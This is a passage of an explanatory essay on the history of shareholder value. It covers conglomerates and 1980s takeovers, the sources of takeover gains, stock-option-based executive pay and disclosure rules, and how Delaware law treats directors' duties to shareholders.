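Knafo and Dutta give a different history in *The Myth of the Shareholder Revolution and the Financialization of the Firm*. They argue that ambitious managers, rather than shareholders, brought about the change, and that it began with the conglomerates of the 1960s.

Firms such as Litton, Gulf & Western and Ling-Temco-Vought (LTV) grew by issuing shares and debt to buy other companies. Between 1961 and 1968, five of the largest bought 341 firms. Gulf & Western's debt rose from 30% of its net worth in 1960 to 150% in 1968. Leasco, an eight-year-old computer-leasing company with $400 million in assets, tried to take over Chemical Bank, which managed $9 billion. Regulators and bankers refused to support the bid, and it collapsed.

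Conglomerates needed a high share price because they paid for acquisitions with their own shares. Suppose a conglomerate has a million shares trading at $20 and earns $1 a share. It issues 500,000 new shares to buy a firm that also earns $1 million but that investors value at only $10 million. The combined company earns $2 million on 1.5 million shares, or $1.33 a share. Earnings per share have risen by a third, although neither business has changed. If investors respond by bidding up the share price, the conglomerate can issue fewer shares to pay for its next acquisition.

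Knafo and Dutta find several connections between these companies and the raiders of the 1980s. Saul Steinberg, who ran Leasco, and Carl Lindner, who built a conglomerate, both became well-known raiders. The two waves of takeovers were also defended in similar terms. Manne supported those of the 1960s, including those by conglomerates, and Jensen later used much the same argument to praise the raiders who broke conglomerates up. Knafo and Dutta could have used another link, which is that the earliest annual report in which Taylor found the phrase "shareholder value" was LTV's, in 1965. Taylor considers this a coincidence, since LTV did not use the phrase again for thirty years.

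On this account, shareholders became active only after raiders were already making gains. The California state pension fund, Calpers, began to organize in 1984 after Texaco paid $1.3 billion to buy out the Bass brothers, who had built up a large stake. Calpers also owned Texaco shares, but could sell them for only about two thirds of the price the brothers received. It wanted a share of the raiders' gains. Consultants, meanwhile, taught established companies to defend themselves against takeovers. Since the late 1960s, Joel Stern had been developing ways to judge managers' decisions by their effect on financial markets, but large companies showed little interest until takeovers threatened them.

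Knafo and Dutta are persuasive about where the raiders' methods came from and who used them. But they accept that the threat of takeover made a wide range of managers worry about their standing in the market, and, like Cheffins, they date this to the 1980s. The conglomerates had declined sharply when share prices fell in the 1970s, and their example alone had not converted the rest of corporate America. The more important disagreement is about responsibility, since Knafo and Dutta think that blaming shareholders' demands excuses the executives who led the change and profited from it.

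### Where the gains came from

When a bidder pays $80 for a $60 share, the seller gains $20. In Manne's theory, the $20 comes from better management. It could also come from workers, taxpayers, customers or the bidder's own shareholders, in which case much of the seller's gain is a loss to them.

A takeover can raise the target's share price whether it leaves society better or worse off. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) illustrates this with three imaginary takeovers, each of which raises the share price by 25%. An oil company lays off 10,000 workers, who immediately find equally good jobs elsewhere, so society is better off. An airline cuts wages by 30% and flies the same routes as before, so shareholders gain roughly what the workers lose. A manufacturer closes factories that several small towns depend on, and local shops and restaurants go bankrupt, which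 leaves society worse off.

They also thought transfers from workers were likely to be large, because most companies spend far more on wages than they earn in profit. Their example is a firm with annual sales of $100, a payroll of $70, materials costing $20 and a profit of $10. If investors require a 10% return, the firm is worth $100. If its managers put half the profit every year into projects worth only half their cost, they waste $2.50 a year and reduce the firm's value by 25%. If they instead invest sensibly but pay workers 5% too much, the extra wages cost $3.50 a year and reduce its value by 35%. A raider can therefore gain more from a small pay cut than from stopping very wasteful investment.

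Whether such a cut is fair or efficient depends on what the workers were promised. A company may pay young employees less than they produce on the understanding that it will pay them more later. Once those employees are older, shareholders would profit from breaking the promise. Shleifer and Summers suggest that shareholders benefit from appointing managers who will refuse to break it, because people work harder for a company they trust. A hostile bidder can remove those managers and break the promise. Workers at other companies may then become less loyal or demand higher pay up front, and the takeover premium does not reflect that cost.

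Bhagat and colleagues, again including Shleifer, tried to measure the sources of the gains by going through company filings and press reports on their 62 contests.

| Possible source | What they found | Who might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Perhaps 10–20% of the average premium | Workers who cannot find equally good jobs |
| Lower taxes | Usually somewhat less than layoffs, but a great deal in management buyouts | Taxpayers |
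| Cuts in investment | Large cuts were rare | Suppliers of equipment and services |
| Overpayment by the bidder | Important in a few cases, usually small | The bidder's shareholders |
| Joining similar businesses | 72% of the assets that changed hands went to companies with similar ones; gain not measured | Customers, if there is less competition |

The figure for layoffs is rough. The economists assumed that dismissing an office worker saved $50,000 a year after tax. At their discount rate of 10%, dismissing 1,000 of them would be worth about $190 million if the saving lasted five years and $500 million if it were permanent. The estimate is too low in one respect, because they counted only reported layoffs. But they also overstated the saving by counting the whole wage, as if the workers had produced nothing.

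Pay cuts for workers who kept their jobs do not seem to have been a major source of gains in most takeovers. Shleifer and Summers found that wage cuts were more than enough to justify the premium when the raider Carl Icahn took over the airline TWA, but that was a single case. Bhagat and colleagues cite a study of union wages by Joshua Rosett in which such cuts explained at most 9% of the premium. So the strong version of the breach-of-trust theory, in which most of the gain comes from workers, has little support. The evidence does not rule out smaller transfers, and little of it concerns suppliers or towns.

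The clearest finding is that takeovers returned businesses to companies in the same industry. Bhide (1988) had also found that hostile takeovers mainly reversed unrelated diversification and moved some businesses into private ownership, and he thought both effects were good for the economy. Combining similar businesses may cut costs, but it may also let the remaining companies raise prices. Bhagat and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from each, so they were more cautious than Bhide.

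The finding also raises a difficulty for Manne's theory. In the 1960s, investors paid high prices for the shares of conglomerates, which helped them buy unrelated businesses. In the 1980s, investors and lenders financed buyers who broke such companies up. Perhaps conditions had changed enough to make both decisions sensible. If not, the takeovers of the 1980s corrected a mistake that the market for corporate control had encouraged in the 1960s.

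### The raiders leave

Managers who feared a takeover could try to raise the share price, but they could also make their companies harder to buy. Many adopted a "poison pill", which typically lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level, making the takeover far more expensive. In *Unocal* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a board to buy back shares from everyone except the hostile bidder. Jensen called this ruling "ludicrous", according to ProMarket. But in *Revlon*, the court required directors who were selling a company to seek the best price.

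Managers also lobbied state legislatures, and by the end of the decade a large majority of states had new laws against takeovers. Jensen complained that special interests were using democratic politics to protect themselves at society's expense. The executives were taking the democratic route that Friedman had recommended, but to escape the pressure to serve shareholders.

Then the market for junk bonds collapsed, and bidders could no longer easily borrow the money. Hostile bids became rare around 1990. In February of that year, the *New York Times* reported that many raiders were inactive and warned that corporate America "could slack off again". The worry was reasonable, since managers had learned to pursue the share price largely out of fear, and the Business Roundtable was still telling directors to weigh the interests of all stakeholders. Later that year, the *Financial Times* asked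 who or what could replace the takeover market. Jensen and Murphy were already proposing to tie executives' pay to the share price instead.

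## Executive pay tied to the share price

A takeover threatens a chief executive only if a bidder turns up, whereas pay tied to the share price can give them a reason to raise it every year. Before proposing that companies use pay in this way, Jensen and Murphy measured how much of an incentive chief executives already had, using *pay-performance sensitivity*, the change in a chief executive's wealth for each $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth.

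### The $3.25 finding

*Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (Jensen and Murphy, 1990) used *Forbes* magazine's surveys of executive pay to estimate that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. The estimate included pay, stock options, shares the executive already owned and the risk of dismissal for bad results. Share ownership contributed far more than pay or the risk of dismissal, even though most chief executives owned a tiny fraction of their companies.

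A sensitivity of $3.25 per $1,000 is equivalent to owning 0.325% of the company. A chief executive with that stake would bear $3,250 of the cost of the $1 million jet in the earlier example, compared with $100,000 for the founder who kept 10% of the shares.

Jensen and Murphy took the argument to a wider audience in the *Harvard Business Review* with *CEO Incentives* (1990), which reported that chief executives' pay varied no more from year to year than that of ordinary employees. They recommended that chief executives own much more of their companies' stock, that their pay bring large rewards for success and real penalties for failure, and that boards be more willing to dismiss them. They did not think executives were overpaid, noting that the average salary and bonus at leading companies, after inflation, was slightly lower in 1982–88 than in 1934–38. They suspected that politicians, unions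 and the press had held down the rewards for exceptional results.

A gain of $3.25 per $1,000 looks less trivial at a large company. A decision that raises the value of a $10 billion company by 1% adds $100 million, of which the chief executive gains $325,000. Frydman and Saks explain in *Executive Compensation* that the better measure depends on the decision. A jet costs about the same at any company, so the gain per $1,000 shows how much an executive would lose by buying one. A new strategy may change a large company's value by more dollars than a small company's, so the gain from a 1% rise is more informative.

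They calculated both measures for the three highest-paid officers at 101 large companies. The table gives the median gain on the officers' shares and options, in year-2000 dollars.

| Period | Per $1,000 rise in the company's value | Per 1% return to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–40 | $1.35 | $18,670 |
| 1950s | $0.45 | $13,975 |
| 1960s | $0.68 | $38,978 |
| 1970s | $0.47 | $21,743 |
| 1980s | $0.55 | $34,679 |
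| 1990s | $0.95 | $120,342 |
| 2000–05 | $1.08 | $227,881 |

The two columns diverge because companies grew. By 2000–05 the first measure was still below its pre-war level, while the second was twelve times higher.

Jensen and Murphy found that salaries responded far more to performance in the 1930s than in the 1970s, but their comparison left out executives' shares and options. When Frydman and Saks included these and adjusted for company growth, the sensitivity to performance was somewhat higher in the early 1960s than in the 1930s, and it fell only modestly in the 1970s. Even then, moving from a middling year for shareholders to a fairly good one raised a typical top officer's pay and gains by 29%. So Jensen and Murphy were right that executives had little to lose by wasting money on perks, but they probably underestimated the incentive to choose a good strategy. Economic theory does not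 give a correct value for either measure.

### How a stock option works

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Under the usual terms, described in *The Trouble with Stock Options* (Hall and Murphy, 2003), the exercise price equals the market price on the day of the grant and the option lasts ten years. The employee can't use the option until it *vests* at the end of a waiting period, and usually forfeits it by leaving before then.

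Suppose a company has 10 million shares trading at $50. One chief executive receives options on 100,000 shares with an exercise price of $50. Another receives 40,000 shares, worth $2 million, which is about what the options might cost the company. Each can choose a safe plan that will raise the share price to $55, or a gamble equally likely to take it to $80 or $20.

| Result | Share price | 100,000 options pay | 40,000 shares are worth |
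|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | $55 | $0.5 million | $2.2 million |
| Gamble succeeds | $80 | $3.0 million | $3.2 million |
| Gamble fails | $20 | Nothing | $0.8 million |
| Gamble, on average | $50 | $1.5 million | $2.0 million |

The gamble costs shareholders $5 a share on average, or $50 million in all. But it triples the average payoff from the options, because the executive gains from a rise above $50 and loses nothing more from a fall further below it. The executive with shares does better with the safe plan. The shareholders of Jensen and Meckling's indebted company had the same reason to gamble, since its lenders bore part of the loss.

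Some of this encouragement is deliberate. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, but a chief executive depends on one for their job, reputation and much of their wealth. Executives may therefore refuse risks that shareholders would like them to take, and Hall and Murphy note that options can offset this caution. The encouragement to take risks weakens once the share price is well above the exercise price. At $80, the options in the example are worth $3 million, and a fall to $60 would cost the executive $2 million of it.

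Boards sometimes lowered the exercise price of options that had become worthless. If the share price fell to $20 and the board lowered the exercise price to match, the executive would make $3 million from a return to $50, while shareholders who had held their shares throughout would gain nothing. Companies largely abandoned this "repricing" after December 1998, when a new accounting rule meant that it reduced their reported profits. Many instead cancelled the old options and waited at least six months to issue new ones at the market price on that later date. Jensen and Murphy (2004) point out in *Remuneration* that this gave executives a reason to keep the share price down in the meantime.

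An ordinary option also rewards luck. If the whole stock market doubles and the company's shares rise with it from $50 to $100, the options in the example pay $5 million, even though the company only matched the market. A company could avoid this by letting the exercise price rise with the market, but few did, partly because of the accounting rules.

### The growth of options

Stock options became attractive in 1950, when Congress let executives pay the low capital gains tax on their option profits instead of the very high income tax of the time. Frydman and Saks find that more than 40% of the companies they studied set up an option plan within five years. But in a typical year of the 1950s, only about 16% of top officers received any options. Options lasted for years, so by the 1960s more than 60% of top officers held some.

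Frydman and Saks estimate that options made up 4% of the average chief executive's pay in the 1950s, 11% in the 1970s and 19% in the 1980s. Englander and Kaufman give a much higher figure of 36% of after-tax pay for 1955–63. The gap may be due to method, because Frydman and Saks value options on the day of the grant, whereas an influential earlier study used the gains executives later made and adjusted them upwards for the tax advantage.

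In the 1990s, stock options became the largest part of chief executives' pay. Hall and Murphy calculate that chief executives' average pay at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, rose from $3.5 million in 1992 to $14.7 million in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. The options portion rose from about $800,000 to nearly $7.2 million, or from under a quarter of the total to about half. Jensen and Murphy's 2004 study gives a lower figure for average pay in 1992, $2.7 million, but a similar one for 2000, $14.0 million.

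Shareholder activists and academics had been calling for pay tied to the share price since the 1980s. High pay had also become a political issue. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush went to Japan with highly paid American executives to ask for trade concessions, and the press compared their pay with that of their Japanese counterparts. With a bill on executive pay pending in the Senate, the SEC let shareholders vote on non-binding pay resolutions and rewrote its disclosure rules. The new rules gave prominence to shareholder returns, but the main pay table had to show only the number of options granted, not their value.

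In 1993, Congress passed a law that stopped public companies from deducting more than $1 million a year of pay for each top executive from their taxable profit, unless the pay depended on performance. Options generally qualified for this exemption. With a corporate tax rate of 35%, raising a salary from $1 million to $2 million would cost a company an extra $350,000 in tax, which it could avoid if the executive made the additional $1 million from options instead.

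The law was meant to restrain pay, but according to Jensen and Murphy, many companies responded by raising salaries to $1 million, which Congress had in effect declared reasonable, and adding options. Something similar had happened after 1984, when Congress taxed "golden parachutes", payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover, if the payments exceeded three times recent annual pay. Hundreds of companies that had never offered golden parachutes introduced them, and three times annual pay became the standard amount.

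### Options that looked free

The accounting rules made options look cheaper still. Under a 1972 standard, a company recorded as an expense only the difference between the market price and the exercise price on the day it fixed the terms, which was zero for an ordinary option. An option could produce an expense if its exercise price moved with the market or if it depended on meeting a performance target. The rule therefore favoured ordinary options, which rewarded executives for luck, such as a rise in the whole market. In 1995 the body that sets American accounting standards recommended that companies record the full value of options as an expense, but it allowed them to report the figure in a footnote instead, and nearly all of them did so until late 2002.

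An option has a cost even if the company spends no cash, because the company could have sold the same right to an investor. Options are also an expensive way to pay employees, who value them less than an investor would because they cannot sell them and already depend on the company for their income. Hall and Murphy estimate that employees value new options at only about half of what they cost the company.

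Hall and Murphy argue that boards and managers overlooked this cost. That would explain two facts that are hard to account for as attempts to improve incentives. By 2002 more than 90% of options by value went to employees below the top five executives, and most of them could do little to affect the share price. The value of new grants also rose and fell with the stock market, because many boards granted a similar number of options every year. If the share price doubled, the same number cost twice as much, but a board that thought of options as free had no reason to grant fewer.

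Companies have reacted to accounting changes in other areas too. Around 1990 a new rule required them to record the future cost of retired workers' health care as it built up. The rule did not change what they would have to spend. Jensen and Murphy cite a study in which 89% of the companies that cut these benefits did so within a year of adopting the rule. Managers seem to have responded to the change in reported profit.

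Both advantages have since ended. Companies have had to record options as an expense since the mid-2000s, and Congress ended the tax exemption for performance pay in 2017.

### Do boards or executives set the pay?

Many economists assumed that boards design pay in the interests of shareholders. On this view, a board offers enough to attract a good chief executive and ties enough of the pay to results to motivate them. Pay might rise because companies have grown, which makes good decisions at the top worth more, or because executives want higher pay when more of it is at risk. Companies also began to compete more for outsiders, who earn more than people promoted from within. Outsiders made up about 15% of new chief executives at large companies in the 1970s and more than a quarter in the 1990s.

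Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, object that this account leaves out directors' own interests. The chief executive influences who stays on the board, and in 2001 the 200 largest American companies paid their directors an average of $152,626. A director who argues about the chief executive's pay risks losing the seat and is less likely to be invited onto other boards. Bebchuk and Fried therefore expect executives to be paid more than they could negotiate with someone independent.

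In their theory, the main limit on pay is outrage among investors and the public. Executives and directors can reduce this outrage by choosing forms of pay that are hard to see or easy to justify, even if these provide worse incentives. The studies they collect mostly fit this theory. Chief executives earn 20–40% more when they also chair the board. Those at companies without a large outside shareholder are paid more for luck, such as when a change in oil prices raises profits. After shareholders proposed resolutions criticizing executive pay, chief executives' annual pay fell by an average of $2.7 million over the next two years.

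Neither theory explains the history of pay well. Frydman and Saks find that a doubling in the average company's value came with a rise in executive pay of about 90% between 1976 and 2005, but only about 6% between 1936 and 1975. If larger companies need to pay more for talent, it is unclear why size mattered so little in the earlier period. Boards in the 1950s and 1960s were also at least as deferential to executives as later boards, so executives should have had the power to pay themselves more.

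Hall and Murphy also doubt that executives became more powerful in the 1990s. Bebchuk and Fried reply that power need not have increased. They argue that regulators and investors were asking for equity pay, so executives could accept options without giving up much cash, and shareholders whose investments were doing well were less inclined to complain. This account is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a change in public mood can explain either high or low pay.

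Bebchuk and Fried see the fixed exercise price of stock options as a sign of executives' influence, because it lets them profit from a rising market. But boards that were only trying to protect reported profits would have chosen the same design, so it is hard to tell from the design which motive led to it. Both explanations could be true, and Bebchuk and Fried present theirs as an addition to the efficient-design view rather than a complete replacement.

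### The advice that companies took

In *The Misapplication of Mr. Michael Jensen* (2010), the sociologists Frank Dobbin and Jiwook Jung compared what agency theorists recommended with what companies did. Companies followed the advice that encouraged risk, such as granting options, borrowing more and concentrating on fewer lines of business. They mostly ignored the advice that would have limited risk, which was for executives to hold substantial stock in their companies and for independent boards to supervise them.

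Frydman and Saks's data partly support this. The median chief executive's holding rose from about 0.03% of the company's shares in the 1980s to 0.07% in the 1990s, so companies did not ignore stock ownership altogether. But the holding was still far too small to deter the purchase of a jet. From the 1990s, top officers also stood to gain more from their options than from their shares.

Jensen and Murphy's call for a real threat of dismissal had less effect. By 2000, 70% of the 1,000 largest companies had agreements to protect executives after a change of control, up from 41% in 1988. Contracts also began to protect executives who lost their jobs for other reasons, including incompetence. Disney gave Michael Ovitz cash and options worth more than $100 million when he left after 14 months. An executive with such a contract and a large grant of options can gain a lot from success but lose little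 from failure.

Murphy has since described his and Jensen's "naïve expectation" that companies would cut salaries and bonuses to make room for options. He still mostly blames Congress for the growth of options, but acknowledges a weakness in the original proposal, which relied on share prices to reflect the long-run effects of a manager's decisions. Executives know things that investors do not, such as whether a good quarter came from better products or from accounting choices, and some misreported profits or backdated options. By 2004, Jensen and Murphy were warning that pay meant to reduce agency problems could also create them if it was badly designed.

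### Total shareholder return in the disclosure rules

American disclosure rules still require companies to report executive pay alongside the return on their shares, so that investors can compare the two. This return, called total shareholder return (TSR), is the change in the share price plus dividends, as a percentage of the starting price. If a share starts the year at $50, ends it at $54 and pays a $1 dividend, its TSR is 10%.

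The SEC's 1992 rules required a graph comparing a company's five-year total shareholder return (TSR) with that of the wider market and of similar companies. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to make companies show how executive pay related to financial performance, taking account of changes in the share price and dividends. Under the rule that the SEC adopted in 2022, larger companies must list executive pay beside their own TSR, the TSR of a peer group, net income and another financial measure of their choice. Boards can still base pay on something other than TSR, but their companies must publish this comparison either way.

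On November 13, the SEC (2026) proposed to simplify the comparison of executive pay with company performance by requiring fewer performance measures. It says the simpler disclosure would still satisfy the Dodd-Frank Act. The act refers to share prices and dividends, so shareholder returns are likely to remain part of the disclosure in some form.

The proposal would also change the measure of pay that companies compare with performance. The current measure revalues stock and options each year until they vest. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that, under the proposed rules, one table would show what a company granted during the year, another would show what its executives earned, and a third would track each award from when it is granted until it is earned. Stock would count as earned when it vests,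 and options when the executive exercises them.

In the earlier example, the options might appear as a grant worth $2 million in 2029 and, if the executive exercised them at a share price of $80, as $3 million of earnings in 2036. This would show more clearly what the options eventually paid. But the comparison with performance would use the earned amount, so seven years of gains could appear beside the results for 2036 alone, and the executive would have chosen that year.

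Most companies would report pay for two executives instead of five. They would have to list an executive's perks only if these came to at least $150,000 a year, up from $10,000. A chief executive could then make considerable personal use of the company jet without it appearing in the pay tables.

Companies had complained about the cost and complexity of the current pay disclosure rules. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports that investors were more supportive of the rules, although many found it hard to follow an award from grant to payout. The current rules remain in force while the SEC takes comments on its proposed changes. If it adopts the changes in 2027, most companies would first have to follow them in 2029.

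## Whether the law requires shareholder value

American law requires directors to aim to benefit shareholders over the long run, but judges rarely ask whether a decision did so. They do not require directors to seek the highest share price unless the company is up for sale. This duty is looser than the duty to maximize profit that many people believe American companies have. If companies did have that stricter duty, the takeovers and stock options of the 1980s and 1990s would only have made managers do what the law already demanded.

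Most US corporate law comes from the states, and a company can choose where it incorporates. Because so many large companies have chosen Delaware, its judges have the most influence over what directors owe and to whom.

### Loyalty, care and the business judgment rule

A fiduciary is someone who must act for another's benefit, as a trustee does when managing a child's inheritance. Directors are fiduciaries for the corporation and its shareholders. In *Back to Basics*, the Delaware judge Lori Will (2026) describes a duty of loyalty, to put the company and its shareholders ahead of oneself, and a duty of care, to make decisions in an informed and diligent way. She says that both duties serve to create long-term value for shareholders, and that the interests of workers, customers or the environment can be "a means, but not an end". She reasons, much as Jensen does, that a board that answers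 to every group is accountable to no one.

The business judgment rule makes these duties much less demanding in practice. When a shareholder challenges a decision, the court presumes that the directors were loyal and informed. Unless the shareholder can show otherwise, the directors win, even if the decision turned out badly. Will argues that judges are not business experts, and that directors who could be sued over every failed venture would stop taking risks.

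The 2010 case *Nemec v. Shrader* shows how much freedom this leaves directors. A company was selling one of its two businesses for about $700 a share, and had the right to buy back its retired employees' shares for $162.46 each. It bought them back before the sale closed, which gave the other shareholders an extra $60 million, and the Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. But Laster (2024) points out in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that the board could also have let the retirees keep their shares, as long as the directors believed that current employees would work harder for a company that treated its retirees well.

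Travis Laster, a Delaware judge, separates the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone sues. Much of the argument over shareholder value comes from confusing the two.

### Henry Ford's dividend

People who think the law requires companies to maximize profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). Henry Ford's company was very profitable, but he had stopped paying special dividends and said he wanted to employ more people and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million. The court said that a company is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but not a different end.

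The court also let Ford go ahead with his new factory. Innov8Social's *Who Said Corporations Have to Maximize* (2011) notes that the famous passage is arguably dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed for the decision and do not bind later courts. Stout also took this view, and she argued in a debate with the law professor Jonathan Macey, *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008), that no modern jurisdiction requires directors to maximize shareholders' wealth.

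Ford might have won outright if he had given a business reason. Mark Roe's *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?* (2021) argues that he had one, since spending on wages and the factory would strengthen Ford's monopoly, but that saying so openly would have put the strategy at risk. Another explanation is that he wanted to deny the Dodges cash for their own car company. Either way, directors could learn from the case that it was safest to justify generosity as good business.

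### The takeover cases

The Delaware Supreme Court first dealt directly with the conflict between shareholders and other groups in *Unocal* (1985), during the wave of hostile takeovers. Mesa Petroleum offered $54 a share in cash for enough stock to give it 51% of Unocal, and planned to pay the remaining shareholders in junk bonds. Shareholders therefore had a reason to sell even at a poor price, to avoid being left with the bonds. Unocal's board promised that if Mesa reached 51%, the company would buy the other 49% with debt that had a face value of $72 a share.

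The court allowed this defence, but it required the directors to show that they saw a real threat to the company and responded reasonably. It did not simply presume that they were loyal, because directors facing a takeover may be protecting their own positions. In judging the threat, the directors could consider the takeover's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps the community.

Some law professors have argued that Delaware directors may favour groups other than shareholders, even at shareholders' long-term expense. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, calls this absurd because the *Unocal* court began from the principle that directors must act in the shareholders' best interests.

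*Revlon* (1986) made the limits clearer. Revlon, a cosmetics company, had resisted a bid from Pantry Pride by exchanging some of its shares for notes, a form of debt. The notes then fell in value. Pantry Pride offered $56.25 a share and said it would top any bid from the investment firm Forstmann Little. The board still agreed to sell to Forstmann for $57.25, on terms that hindered other bidders. In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of the notes. The court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. Once they had decided to sell, they had to get the best price for shareholders, and the noteholders were entitled only to what their contract gave them.

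The duty is easiest to enforce in a cash sale. Shareholders will have no further stake in the company, so the price is all they will get from it. A judge can compare two cash offers without knowing anything about the company's business.

In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the court refused to extend this duty to a company that had not put itself up for sale. Time, a magazine publisher, had agreed to merge with Warner Communications when Paramount offered Time's shareholders cash, eventually $200 a share. Time's directors rejected the offer and restructured the Warner deal as a purchase, which did not need a shareholder vote. The court allowed this, holding that directors may choose a plan "without regard to a fixed investment horizon". In 2011, a lower Delaware court similarly let the directors of Airgas use a poison pill to block a bid above the market price, because they reasonably believed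 the company was worth more than the bid.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with a legal duty to maximize the share price. In the chain from social welfare to quarterly earnings, the objective closest to the directors' legal duty is long-run firm value. A board can decide that the market has misjudged that value, and a court will often accept the board's judgment.

### Craigslist's culture

The directors of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements, were unusually open about having an aim other than shareholder value. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company's shares, and the founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, held the rest. In 2008, after eBay began to compete with Craigslist, the two men staggered the elections of directors, created a poison pill, and issued new shares in a way that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%. eBay would have needed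 25% to be sure of choosing one of three directors elected at once.

Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* reports that in 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's corporate cases, upheld the staggered elections but cancelled the pill and the share issue. Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as a way to protect the company's culture. The judge, William Chandler, replied that directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for stockholders.

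*eBay v. Newmark* does not decisively prove that maximizing shareholder wealth is the only lawful objective, although *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) reports that many commentators took it that way. Voss (2010), in *The eBay Decision*, notes that it was the first Delaware ruling on a private company's poison pill. Two controlling shareholders had used their power against a third shareholder, and Chandler's opinion (Delaware Courts) judged the pill under the *Unocal* test, which is stricter than the business judgment rule. Chandler did not order Craigslist to charge for its free advertisements. If its directors had said that free advertisements attracted users and made the company more valuable, the business judgment rule would probably have protected that choice.

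### Stout and Strine

Stout wrote in *The Shareholder Value Myth* that "chasing shareholder value is a managerial choice, not a legal requirement." She argued that directors may pursue other goals, such as better products, secure jobs or the public interest, as long as they do not use their power to enrich themselves.

Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, rejected such views in a 2015 article that Laster quotes at length. Strine wrote that directors must, within the limits of their discretion, "make stockholder welfare their sole end", and may help other groups only as a means to it. He accused advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending that the law says otherwise. He thought people who wanted to protect workers or the environment should seek stronger regulation instead of relying on directors' goodwill.

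Stout and Strine are both partly right. Stout denied that there was "any enforceable legal duty" to maximize profits or the share price, which is nearly true of ordinary business decisions. Strine was describing what directors are supposed to aim for, and Delaware's highest court supports him. A board can safely raise wages to keep good workers, but it admits to a breach if it announces that the raise will hurt shareholders in the long run and that it does not care. Competent lawyers will stop directors from saying this, so courts seldom decide such cases.

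The remaining disagreement is about which mistake does more harm. Stout worried that directors who believed in the duty would neglect everyone else, while Strine worried that reformers who denied the duty existed would neglect regulation. His advice to pursue regulation is harder to follow if companies can weaken it, a problem Friedman's argument also faced. In 2021, after leaving the court, Strine wrote that corporate power had made outside regulation much less effective, and he showed more sympathy for changing corporate law, though he still agreed that existing law put shareholders first.

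### Laws that mention other groups

In 1983 Pennsylvania passed a law that let directors consider employees, suppliers, customers and communities when making decisions. More than thirty states eventually adopted these "constituency statutes", many during the fight over hostile takeovers, but Delaware did not.

These statutes gave a board another reason to refuse a bid, but they did little for the groups they named. Nearly all of them permit but do not require directors to consider other interests, and they generally do not let a worker or a town sue a board that fails to do so. They also left the votes with shareholders. The business judgment rule already gave directors most of the same freedom in everyday decisions. Strine's 2015 article called for giving these groups stronger protection through "enforceable rights that they can wield".

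The history also suggests that permission alone has little effect. Many states passed these laws in the 1980s, but in the following decade large companies gave their executives more stock options and adopted the language of shareholder value more widely.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, James McRitchie, a shareholder in Facebook and Instagram's parent company, Meta, sued because he wanted directors to take a broader view of shareholders' own interests. He argued that most of Meta's investors also owned shares in many other companies, so they lost money if Meta profited by harming the rest of the economy. Institutional investors, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares.

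Suppose an investor owns 1% of every company, and one company finds a way to make an extra $1 billion that costs the others $3 billion. The investor gains $10 million on the first company and loses $30 million on the rest. McRitchie claimed that directors owed a duty to investors in this position. His complaint relied on press reports about Meta's internal research, including a finding that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. It also described a change to Facebook that increased engagement but, according to internal memos, made the site "an angrier place".

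Laster assumed that the allegations were true and dismissed the case anyway. He held that a company's directors owe their duty to its shareholders only as shareholders of that company. He found support in *Revlon*, where many noteholders had been shareholders weeks earlier and some probably still were, but the directors could not favour them as noteholders. He also pointed to mergers, where courts ask whether the seller's shareholders got enough, even though an investor with equal stakes in the buyer and the seller gains nothing from a higher price.

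McRitchie's rule would not have aligned directors with the public interest either. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who observe that competitors with the same owners could raise the value of those owners' portfolios at customers' expense, by producing less and charging more.

The ruling does not force a company to ignore all harm outside the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that boards may consider such harm but don't have to. Laster says that directors should consider it when it threatens their own company's long-run value. Directors also cannot knowingly break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. A company can also write a different duty into its charter or become a public benefit corporation.

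But someone has to choose that alternative. At Meta, the shareholder votes that Hart and Zingales recommend could not have changed the company's policy without Mark Zuckerberg's support, because he held 13.6% of the equity but a majority of the votes.

### Delaware's changes in 2025 and 2026

Delaware has since made some shareholder lawsuits harder to win. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) explains that recent rulings had subjected more deals with controlling shareholders to a demanding test of fairness. In March 2025 the legislature responded with SB 21, which protects such deals if disinterested directors or minority shareholders approve them under set conditions. Some deals need approval from both groups. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) adds that the law limits shareholders' demands to inspect company records,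 which can help them build a case.

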